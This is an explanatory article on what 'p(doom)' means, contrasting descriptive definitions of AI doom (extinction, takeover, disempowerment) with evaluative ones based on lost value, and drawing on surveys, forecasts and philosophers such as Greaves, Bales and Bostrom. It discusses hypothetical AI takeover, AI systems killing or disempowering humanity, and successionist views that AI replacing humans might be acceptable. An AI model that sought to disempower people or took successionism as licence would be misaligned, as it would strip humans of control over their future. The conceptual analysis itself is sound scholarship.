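# Evaluative and descriptive definitions of AI doom

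## What p(doom) is and two ways to define doom

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to an outcome they call doom. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of X. Researchers, company heads and journalists cite these figures as a quick measure of how worried someone is. Published figures span almost the whole scale. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put his below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.9% or more.

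The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in a 2009 comment there. Few people outside that circle used it until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about AI. It reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted an accusation that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many of those readers had not known that AI researchers estimate the probability that humanity will end.

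### A degree of belief

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident a person is. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and few of the people who give a figure base it on a formal model. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a guess about a sports match. A viewer who gives team A a 20% chance of winning might accept a bet against team A at odds of 4 to 1, risking four pounds to win one, even if the two teams have never met. The viewer expects to win one pound 80% of the time and lose four pounds 20% of the time, so the bet breaks even on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). Stating a probability of 20% amounts to saying that these odds are fair. The explainer also acknowledges that people's figures change with what they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

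The comparison holds up well, except that doom has no equivalent of the rules and scoreboard that let everyone watching a match agree on what counts as a win for team A. Two people who wanted to bet on doom would first have to write down what counts as doom, and they might find that they had been using the word differently.

### Two public figures

In September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of the news outlet Axios, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

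Amodei named no event, and news outlets interpreted his answer differently. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that things go south with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", but its post about the same exchange used a broader wording, asking whether AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, which reproduces that post, took the answer to cover existential risks, serious misuse of AI, and threats to the systems that societies run on. So one reader could conclude that Amodei gives humanity a 25% chance of being destroyed, and another that he gives those odds to a much wider range of calamities. His two percentages also add up to 100, so taken literally, they leave no room for a middling future, and he gave no rule for sorting futures into good and bad. He was probably speaking loosely.

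A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly answered Coxon's resignation post. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own probability above 10% within the next decade. The statement appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). The outcome here is an event, the death of all humans within ten years, and an observer could tell whether it had happened without judging whether it was bad.

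Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks used both kinds of wording in one sentence. In the version Axios quotes, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Extinction is a specific event, but the words in parentheses include anything else about as bad. Nolan ends the quotation at "extinction", so a reader of that article would not know that Marks meant something broader. Nolan also likens Hubinger's 10% to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The second figure matches Hubinger's, but Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies.

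Journalists now routinely list such figures together. Axios cites Amodei's 25%, along with Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, as evidence that others have long shared Hubinger's position. Anyone reading the list would conclude that Amodei is the most worried of the three.

One person could consistently agree with both Amodei's statement and Hubinger's. For example, a forecaster could give 12% to human extinction, 13% to other terrible outcomes such as a permanent tyranny, and 75% to a very good future, all over the same ten years. For anyone who regards extinction as terrible, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" is compatible with a chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 25%. Conversely, a chance of extinction just above 10% implies that the chance of things going really badly is at least that high, but sets no upper limit. Even that minimum depends on a value judgment.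 Successionists, who hold that the replacement of humanity by suitable AI would be acceptable or good, could think extinction likely and a bad outcome unlikely.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the figures also differ in their time horizon, from five years to two hundred, and in whether they assume that human-level or superhuman AI already exists. Two speakers can resolve these differences by specifying a date and a condition, but they still won't have agreed on what doom is.

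### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

Suppose a river floods a valley. "The river rose two metres" is a description that anyone can check against a gauge, while "The flood was a disaster" is a judgment about what happened. A shopkeeper whose stock is under water and a farmer whose fields have gained a layer of good silt can agree on how far the river rose but disagree about whether the flood was a disaster, and a more accurate gauge would not settle that disagreement.

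Definitions of doom can be descriptive or evaluative. A descriptive definition, such as "all humans die", specifies what happens without using any notion of good or bad. An evaluative definition classifies an outcome by how bad it is or how much value it loses, as in "the future goes terribly" or "we lose most of what the future could have been worth". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this distinction for the related term "existential catastrophe", which is roughly extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held. She calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts.

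A descriptive definition can be imprecise. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's post, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. Losing control is an event, but it would be hard to date. The death of most people is a different event, and it falls short of extinction. People who use descriptive definitions can therefore also disagree about doom simply because they have picked different events.

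People can choose a descriptive definition because of their values. A town may set its flood alarm at two metres because water gets into houses at that height. The alarm responds only to the height, but the town chose that height because ruined houses are bad. Greaves makes the corresponding point about catastrophe. People discuss these events because they would be so bad, but it does not follow that the definition has to mention badness. A writer can make an evaluative definition descriptive by replacing its value words with a description of the cases the writer believes matter. This replacement depends on the writer's values and beliefs about what is likely to happen, so someone with other values or beliefs may find that the new definition differs greatly from the old one.

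The choice of definition also determines where disagreements about values appear. People with different values who share a descriptive definition agree on which events count as doom but argue about how bad those events would be, whereas those who share an evaluative definition agree that doom is terrible but argue about what counts. Greaves sees no clear advantage for discussion either way. But an evaluative definition makes a person's probability of doom depend on their values, because they have to judge which futures are bad enough to count before adding up the chances. With a descriptive definition, their values affect the probability only insofar as they influence the forecast itself.

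People can go a long time without noticing which kind of definition they use. Someone who is sure that any AI that seizes control will kill everyone, and that the future will otherwise be splendid, gets the same p(doom) from the descriptive definition "all humans die" and the evaluative definition "the future goes terribly". The figures differ only for people who expect something in between. *Levels of Doom*, an essay on this ambiguity, traces the problem to disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over humanity's future. Some people assume that disempowerment leads to extinction, while others picture a fairly pleasant life. "Doom" causes the same confusion because it can mean either disempowerment or extinction.

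### Seven test futures

The in-between cases test how useful a definition is, so it helps to have a fixed set of them. Each of the seven futures below is permanent, and AI plays a decisive part in bringing it about.

- A: Every human dies. The AI systems that remain feel nothing, and no being that can feel ever comes after them.
- B: AI systems kill every human. The systems that remain are conscious, and they flourish.
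- C: AI systems control nearly everything. Humans survive and live well on a small share of the resources.
- D: Humans freely hand the world over to conscious, flourishing AIs. They then dwindle by choice, perhaps in the end to none.
- E: A human dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent.
- F: Humans are free and comfortable, but they realise less than 1% of the value that they could have attained.
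- G: Humans stay in control and realise most of that value.

A and B are equally final for the humans who die, but they differ in whether anyone is left for whom things can go well. Greaves argues that the replacement of Homo sapiens by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans matter. She adds that even AIs that feel nothing could, after humans are gone, create great numbers of other beings with good lives, and then the loss might not be catastrophic either. The last clause of A excludes this possibility.

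B and D may end with the same inhabitants, but in B the AIs killed everyone to get there, while in D nobody was forced. That difference matters to someone who cares about consent or about the people alive during the change, but not to someone who looks only at the final state.

*Levels of Doom* is concerned about case C. The essay observes that many people feel they have little power today and are all right, so they may not see a future in which AIs run things and humans live well as doom. It argues that a good future would also leave humans free to grow into far more capable beings, with no hard limit on how much they could matter in the long run. In C, that limit is permanent, even if humans live well.

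In E, the species survives and a very small number of humans are in charge. A definition that requires human deaths or AIs in power would not count this as doom. Yet Greaves lists a permanent totalitarian regime, under which most future people live in misery, among the outcomes that worry analysts of existential risk about as much as extinction does.

The descriptions of F and G contain the word "value", and B, C and D make value judgments less openly, with "flourish" and "live well". An observer therefore can't always tell from the physical facts alone which letter applies. Suppose ten billion contented people never leave the solar system. Someone who thinks that more good lives make a better future will file this world under F, because the other galaxies are empty. Someone who mainly wants the people who exist to fare well may deny that 99% of the value is missing, and file it under G.

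Which of the seven count as doom depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether humans are dead, A and B clearly count, and D is uncertain. Someone who asks instead how much has been lost would surely include A, but might exclude B and include E, F, or both. C could count or not, depending on whether losing control is bad in itself or only because of what usually comes with it.

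## Extinction, takeover and disempowerment as descriptive definitions

Extinction looks like the easiest kind of doom to define without judging how bad it is. A forecaster can ask whether everyone will die and leave the ethics for later. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, takes this approach with the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Takeover and disempowerment are harder to define, but people usually intend these words to name an event too. In all three cases, the wording tends to reintroduce value judgments.

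### Extinction

Greaves begins with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the extinction of the human species", and finds two faults in it. The first is that humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run out of usable energy. If humans lasted as long as physics allowed, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. So she adds that the extinction must be premature.

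Her other objection is to the word "species". If humans kept evolving until their descendants belonged to a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves therefore refers to intelligent, sentient life instead of the human species (sentience is the capacity to feel). She considers adding "on Earth" but rejects it, because people who had moved to good homes on other planets would not be extinct. She also doesn't want to include life anywhere in the universe, since the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make the end of life from Earth any less of a loss. This leads her to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

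Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive, but that is debatable because "premature" has two readings. It could mean "before the last moment that physics allows", which is a factual matter. On this reading, almost any extinction is premature, even that of a civilisation that flourished for a billion years and stopped slightly short of the limit. It could also mean "too early", which requires a value judgement about how long would have been long enough. If people freely chose to have no more children after ten million good years, their extinction would be premature on the first reading, but some would say it was not too early.

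The change from "human" to "intelligent, sentient" also makes the event harder to observe. Futures A and B could look identical from the outside, with no humans and many machines. Under the amended definition, only A is a catastrophe, because its machines feel nothing while those in B do. Whether a machine feels anything is a question of fact, but nobody has a reliable test for it.

Greaves herself objects that even the amended definition is too narrow. It excludes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population subsists forever without advanced technology, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. She therefore turns to definitions based on lost value.

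Forecasters need questions whose answers can eventually be checked, so they tend to use dates and headcounts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute explain that AI extinction in the tournament meant that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. A separate question about AI catastrophe asked whether more than 10% of humans would die within five years. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. These deadlines replace the word "premature", so the definition doesn't depend on a judgment about how long humanity ought to last.

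The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of catastrophe from AI. The medians for AI experts were 3% and 12%. Both terms are defined descriptively, but each group's figure for catastrophe is four to six times its figure for extinction. Hadshar and the institute also list the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 10%, but caution against a direct comparison because Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which is a broader category with a later deadline.

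Numerical cutoffs produce odd results near the boundary. A comfortable colony of 4,900 people counts as extinction, but a starving population of 5,100 does not. The threshold presumably reflects a belief that such a small population would be unlikely to recover. In a follow-up survey, the institute dropped the cutoff and asked participants about "human extinction" without giving further details, so the word did not have a fixed meaning even within one project.

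A headcount also needs a rule about who is human. Suppose that over a century everyone is uploaded, meaning that their brain is scanned and they carry on as a computer program. By a strict count humans are then extinct, because no living member of the species remains, but someone who thinks the uploads are the same people would say that nobody died. Smaller alterations raise the same problem. If a rule excluded anyone who depended on an electronic brain implant to stay alive, then saving patients with such implants could count as moving humanity closer to extinction. The person writing the question can specify a rule for these cases, and the definition stays descriptive. But it is hard to see how they would choose the rule without asking whether anything important had been lost, and forecasters who don't read it will apply their own.

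### Takeover and disempowerment

Disempowerment is the condition of having lost control, and takeover is one way humans could end up in it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He mentions two other routes to disempowerment. A group of humans could use AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it.

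Disempowerment can also be slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlicka, 2026) discusses a recent class of scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence over key parts of society, without a sudden seizure of power, as AI systems overtake human experts in many connected fields. Someone who expects this could consistently give a low probability of takeover and a high probability of disempowerment.

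Bales distinguishes three things that disempowerment might mean. The first is domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Power here is the ability to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Bales includes "illegitimate" because power over someone can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but doesn't disempower the players, because they consent and benefit. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections any more. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence, so a dictatorship like E would not disenfranchise humanity in his sense.

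AI could bring about any one of these without the others. Bales points out that AI systems have a reason to control people only if they are strong enough to do so but weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone. A much stronger system might have no interest in controlling humans but take the resources they live on, which would be incapacitation without domination. A system with modest goals might control some people's actions but have no interest in the direction of civilisation as a whole. A single probability of "disempowerment" therefore combines several forecasts that depend on different assumptions about how capable and how ambitious AI systems will be.

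Severe incapacitation is the hardest of the three to regard as anything short of a catastrophe, since it can leave people without the means to live. Domination might be much milder. Suppose AI systems become rich and pay humans good wages to work towards the systems' own ends. Bales considers one view on which power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. On that view, the AI systems dominate these workers. They don't on a second view Bales considers, on which power isn't domination if the people subject to it actually benefit. The workers' lives are the same whichever view is right, and they may be good.

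Disenfranchisement could also leave people well off. In one of Bales's examples, a galactic version of future C, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans have no say in nearly everything that happens, but they run a flourishing society on Earth.

Some people would deny that this is disempowerment. Bales leaves the question somewhat open, because he finds it hard to separate from whether the arrangement is bad. The more undesirable it is, he thinks, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment. He thinks it matters whether the AI systems' civilisation is morally good, and whether morality demands that vast resources go towards good ends. He also distinguishes between judging the arrangement in advance and judging it once it exists. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it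 might be just for them to have more influence, but that would not mean people should want to create them.

The words "illegitimate" and "flourishing" also raise such questions, which a descriptive definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Bales acknowledges that he sometimes uses what philosophers call thick concepts, words such as "domination" that both describe and evaluate.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes up Bales's three notions but draws the line differently. It holds that humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. In future C, people may have kept control of everything that matters to them if they care only about their own lives and communities, but they have lost control of nearly all of it if they also care about what happens in the rest of the galaxy. The answer depends on the values of the people living in C,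 not the observer's, and an observer could in principle discover those values by asking.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on whether people can reverse their loss of influence. Under its definition, humans can be numerous and prosperous but still disempowered if they have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic means of restoring it. People are not disempowered when AI does work they used to do, as long as they can still challenge and revise the arrangement. This test is mostly descriptive, and it separates ordinary delegation from a permanent handover fairly well. The word "meaningful" is harder to apply, because the paper represents human influence as a value from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but someone still has to decide how low it must fall before humans count as disempowered.

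Even if humanity were clearly disempowered, it would remain an open question whether that was a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known argument about AI systems that seek power, which concludes that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He notes that a critic could distinguish between notions of disempowerment, as Bales does, and question whether the most worrying ones will come about. The critic could also deny the last step of the argument. Possible reasons are that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, and that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. But Thorstad offers these as reasons why "a future without humanity" might not be catastrophic, which shifts the subject from disempowerment to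 extinction, as the assumptions described in *Levels of Doom* also do. The reasons therefore have little bearing on C, where humans are still alive.

### Three answers from one forecaster

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes, including three that could each be taken as his p(doom). *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future within those ten years.

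The figures add up to 88%, but they overlap. Of the 20% for mass death, Christiano attributed 11 percentage points to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive wars. The chance of a takeover or mass death is therefore 22% + 9% = 31%. He then added 15% for other ways of ruining the future, which brings the total to 46%. His forecast divides into five outcomes that do not overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
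|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive those ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The 15% is explicitly evaluative. Christiano's examples are humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments, and identifying a dystopia or an unwise commitment requires some view of what is good. The 46% also depends on a judgment about the second row. Christiano acknowledged that a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future, but he expected it to be pretty bad on average and included every takeover in the total. Someone who would be content with life in future C could accept all five probabilities and still object to including every takeover.

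Even the descriptive parts use terms loosely. Christiano gives a 9% probability that most humans die without a takeover, then calls the same 9% "extinction" when he adds up the 46%. If 60% of people died, most humans would be dead, but more than three billion would remain. Christiano later said he had been imprecise here and advised readers to treat all his numbers as very rough.

The remaining 54% includes futures that are terrible for a very long time but not irreversibly so, which means it is not his probability of a good future either. A commenter on the charts describes one in which AI keeps an immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance.

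### "Similarly permanent and severe"

In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues ran a larger successor to the survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan compared with Hubinger's estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. Grace and her colleagues asked about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave each participant one of three versions of the question. A separate question was about high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that it will exist and say how good or bad its long-run impact on humanity would be.

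| What participants estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

In the first three rows, extinction counts however bad it is, but disempowerment counts only if it is as severe as extinction, which each participant has to judge. Two researchers who both expect future C will give different answers if one thinks that losing control forever is about as bad as extinction and the other would be happy to live in that future.

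The question about "extremely bad" outcomes is evaluative, but it concerns what is bad for humanity, so a participant who welcomed flourishing AI successors could still call extinction extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the median answer to this question is close to the medians for the other questions. The paper says this might suggest that most of the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes was for extinction or similar disempowerment.

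The means fit this less well. If extinction and equally severe disempowerment are extremely bad for humanity, the probability of an extremely bad outcome should be at least as high as theirs. But the mean across the three extinction questions, weighted by the number of answers, is about 16.6%, nearly twice the 9% for extremely bad outcomes. About 2,700 people answered the evaluative question, and nearly as many answered one of the other three. These groups overlap considerably because each participant received two of the four questions.

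Some participants may have thought that these outcomes would not be so bad, but the question format is a likelier explanation. The evaluative question asked people to divide 100% among several kinds of impact, which would have reminded them of the good and middling possibilities. Other evidence also suggests that wording mattered. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a higher figure than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. The survey paper also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Because the way a question is asked can have such large effects, the survey cannot show how far its numbers reflect participants'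 values.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) later adapted the question's wording for the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. The paper lists several likely reasons for the gap between this and the 16.2% among AI researchers, including a self-selected audience, changes to the question and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress. The two groups may also have understood "severe" differently, but their answers alone would not show this.

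### The definitions applied to the seven futures

The table shows which futures count as doom under four of these definitions. "Disempowerment" here means that humanity as a whole permanently loses control over its future.

| Future | Human extinction | Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | AI takeover | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all humans die, and unfeeling AI remains | Yes | Yes | Depends on how they died | Yes |
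| B: AI kills all humans, and conscious AI flourishes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: AI controls nearly everything, and humans live well | No | No | Yes, unless humans meant to give it control | Yes |
| D: humans freely hand over the world and dwindle | Only if none remain | No | No | Yes, by choice |
| E: permanent human dictatorship | No | No | No | No |
| F: free, comfortable humans realise under 1% of the attainable value | No | No | No | No |
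| G: humans stay in control and realise most of that value | No | No | No | No |

Future D is the hardest to classify. Under the tournament's rules, a population that fell below 5,000 by 2100 could count as extinction even if everyone had died of old age, but someone would have to decide whether AI had caused it. The entry for disempowerment is also open to dispute. Bales notes that humans might leave behind a plan for AI systems to carry out, in which case humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation.

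None of the four definitions covers E, because a human is in charge, even though almost every other human has lost control. Rewording one of them slightly, to "Nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over the future", would include E without making the definition more evaluative. F can't be included so easily, because humans there are alive, free and in charge, just as they are in G. The only stated difference between F and G is how much of the attainable value humans realise.

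## Existential catastrophe as lost value

Some philosophers wanted one term for extinction and everything comparably bad, so they defined existential catastrophe to include the loss of a good future. Their definitions can therefore cover futures such as E and F.

### Destroyed potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), introduced the concept. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four classes:

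- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or because someone intended it.
- Crunches: human life continues, but it can never develop into posthumanity, a stage at which people or their successors have far greater abilities than humans do now.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
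- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a minuscule amount of them compared with what it could have had.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is "desirable". He gives the example of the many people alive today who would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition that takes eighty years is an existential disaster, because without a breakthrough in life extension nearly all of them will die before it is complete. Bostrom doesn't say whether "desirable" should have this meaning. Two people who were both certain of that smooth transition could therefore put the probability of a shriek at 0% and 100% because they define "desirable" differently.

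In the same paper, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes and all causes, not just extinction or AI.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gave the definition that people now quote most often. An existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". He also replaced the four earlier classes with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that can't be put right and that allows only a small part of the value it could otherwise have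 realised. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes and the other two, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, as normative, which makes the concept of existential catastrophe partly evaluative. He also defines "premature" extinction factually, as extinction before technological maturity.

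Bostrom's descriptive classes still reflect his values. A contented civilisation that freely stopped inventing things halfway to technological maturity would count as an existential catastrophe, whether or not its members were missing anything. Bostrom counts it as one because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of this field, calls his definitions "techno-utopian" and regards the later definitions based on expected value as very similar. The label fits permanent stagnation better than it fits the expected-value definitions, because someone who thinks the contented civilisation is as good as any future could be can apply those definitions and find no loss.

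The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice* (2020), he divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord says that merely locking in the present state of the world would be a catastrophe if humanity's potential is much greater. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term results may be catastrophic. People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense without noticing it.

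### Judging before and after the fact

Greaves replaces "potential" with value. In her simplest evaluative definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity died out immediately and painlessly.

This definition uses the value that the future actually turns out to have, so people often can't know at the time whether a catastrophe has happened. In one of Greaves's examples, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that people overthrow it first. The takeover then has about a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe, but if people do overthrow the regime, it never was one. A trivial act can also be an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly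 changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and a century later one of those people might set up a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe but sees no harm in doing so, since nobody could have predicted the result and the label gives people no reason to stop helping strangers.

Her alternative is to judge in advance by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before the dictatorship takes over. After the takeover, people have a 1% chance of escaping. The future will be worth 100 if they escape and 0 if the regime lasts, so its expected value just after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. Humanity has lost 99% of the expected value, so the takeover is a catastrophe even if people later escape.

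Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed an expected-value definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) because of a similar case. They argued that Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer when there is a slight chance of escape from a takeover. It seems wrong to say that such a takeover is not a catastrophe, but if humanity recovers, the loss was not permanent. On their definition, an escape that raises the expected value from 1 back to 100 is a separate event, an "existential eucatastrophe", the good counterpart of a catastrophe. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, that is a second catastrophe, even though the expected value falls only from 1 to 0, because all the remaining value is lost.

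The two ways of judging give almost the same p(doom) if the chance of escape is 1%, but the gap is larger if the chance is 40%. The expected value then falls from 100 to 40, which is a catastrophe for anyone who counts a loss of more than half as one. A forecaster who gives this takeover a 10% probability adds 10 percentage points to their p(doom) if they judge in advance, but only 6 if they judge after the fact, because people escape in 40% of cases.

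Greaves also considers whether "potential" could mean something other than expected value. If it means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape doesn't reduce it, because the best future is still possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But then a permanent dictatorship might not count as a loss of potential, because what makes it so bad is that people will not act well. Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is expected value.

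Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes a case she admits is unrealistic, in which a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all, but life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss is as large as the loss from extinction, but it is temporary.

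Judging in advance also requires a choice of probabilities. Suppose a resistance movement reasonably believes it has an even chance of overthrowing a dictatorship, but the dictator's inner circle knows that its AI has made the regime permanent. On the resistance's evidence, the expected value is 50, and it drops to 0 if the secret comes out. On a simple expected-value definition, the discovery would be an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened. Greaves avoids this with a method called counterfactual imaging, which considers what an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal. The discovery doesn't make the regime permanent, so the expected value stays at 50 on this method.

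Greaves bases the probabilities on the evidence available to the person judging. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, an option Greaves takes seriously. Her example of an objective chance is President Kennedy's estimate that nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had a probability of between one in three and one half. If the probabilities depend on evidence, two people with the same values can disagree about whether the same takeover is an existential catastrophe, because one has better reason to expect it to end.

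### How large is a large fraction?

Greaves represents the "large fraction" by the Greek letter α (alpha), a number below 1. Leaving aside the condition of permanence, an event is an existential catastrophe if

value before − value after > α × (value before − value under extinction)

where each value is an expected value. Suppose the expected value is 100 before some event, 30 after it, and 0 under extinction. The event costs 70 of the 100 that extinction would cost. If α is 0.5, the loss only has to exceed 50, so the event is a catastrophe. If α is 0.9, the loss has to exceed 90, so it isn't.

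No observation could show which α is right. Greaves suggests 0.9 but says 0.5 would also be reasonable. She thinks α should be somewhat vague because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague. Ord leaves his threshold vague too, but says that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe, so a future that keeps 30% probably wouldn't count as one. Two people who agree on the probability and value of every possible future could still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe because they chose different thresholds.

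Whether an event is a catastrophe also depends on how much value would remain after extinction. Suppose the world would still be worth 25 without humans, perhaps because wild animals would live well. Extinction would then destroy only 75, so a loss of 70 is 93% of what is at stake and now counts as a catastrophe even if α is 0.9.

These definitions assume that extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves acknowledges that some people reject this, for instance because they give far more weight to preventing suffering than to happiness, or because they think humans harm other animals so much that an early end would be for the best. For someone who expects the future to be worth −10 and values extinction at 0, the formula breaks down. If α is 0.5, an event is a catastrophe if the loss exceeds −5, so an event that changes nothing counts because its loss is 0, while extinction doesn't because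 its loss is −10. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different benchmark but leaves open what it should be.

The choice of α would hardly matter if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Whether α is 0.5 or 0.9, a future that keeps 2% of the value is a catastrophe and one that keeps 98% is not. Bostrom has said that the concept is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that they probably won't, partly because different groups may end up with shares of the universe's resources and use them differently, which would produce futures of intermediate value.

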